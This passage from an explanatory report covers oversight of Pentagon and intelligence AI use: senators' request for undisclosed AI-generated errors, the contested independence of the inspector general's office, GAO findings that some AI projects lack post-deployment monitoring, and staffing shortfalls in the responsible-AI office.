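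The request for undisclosed cases may be the most useful part, because two known failures aren't enough to tell how often such failures happen. But the senators also write that good tradecraft should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", which no amount of checking can guarantee. An agency can more realistically promise to find errors quickly and show what it did about them.

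The Gulf News account mentions no reply from either department or from the inspectors general. Another investigation may examine some of the same issues. *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026) reports that in June the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and USAID, the foreign aid agency, were about to begin a comprehensive review of the war, led by the Pentagon's inspector general.

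That office's independence is in dispute. In November 2025, House Oversight Democrats (2025) wrote to Hegseth about his overhaul of it, quoting experts who called the overhaul "a coordinated assault on oversight, accountability, and whistleblowers". The letter came from his political opponents, but the concern matters for AI cases because an analyst who saw a warning ignored may be the only person able to report it.

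The GAO, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a 14 October report on how the Pentagon follows its own principles for responsible AI. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and they can't represent all 300. But without monitoring, nobody will know which of a system's claims to withdraw.

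The office responsible for these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council for sharing solutions across the Pentagon didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told auditors that they had run into problems during those months that more collaboration could have helped with. The auditors recommended giving the council a charter with a fixed meeting schedule and dealing with the staff shortage, but Pentagon officials had said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.
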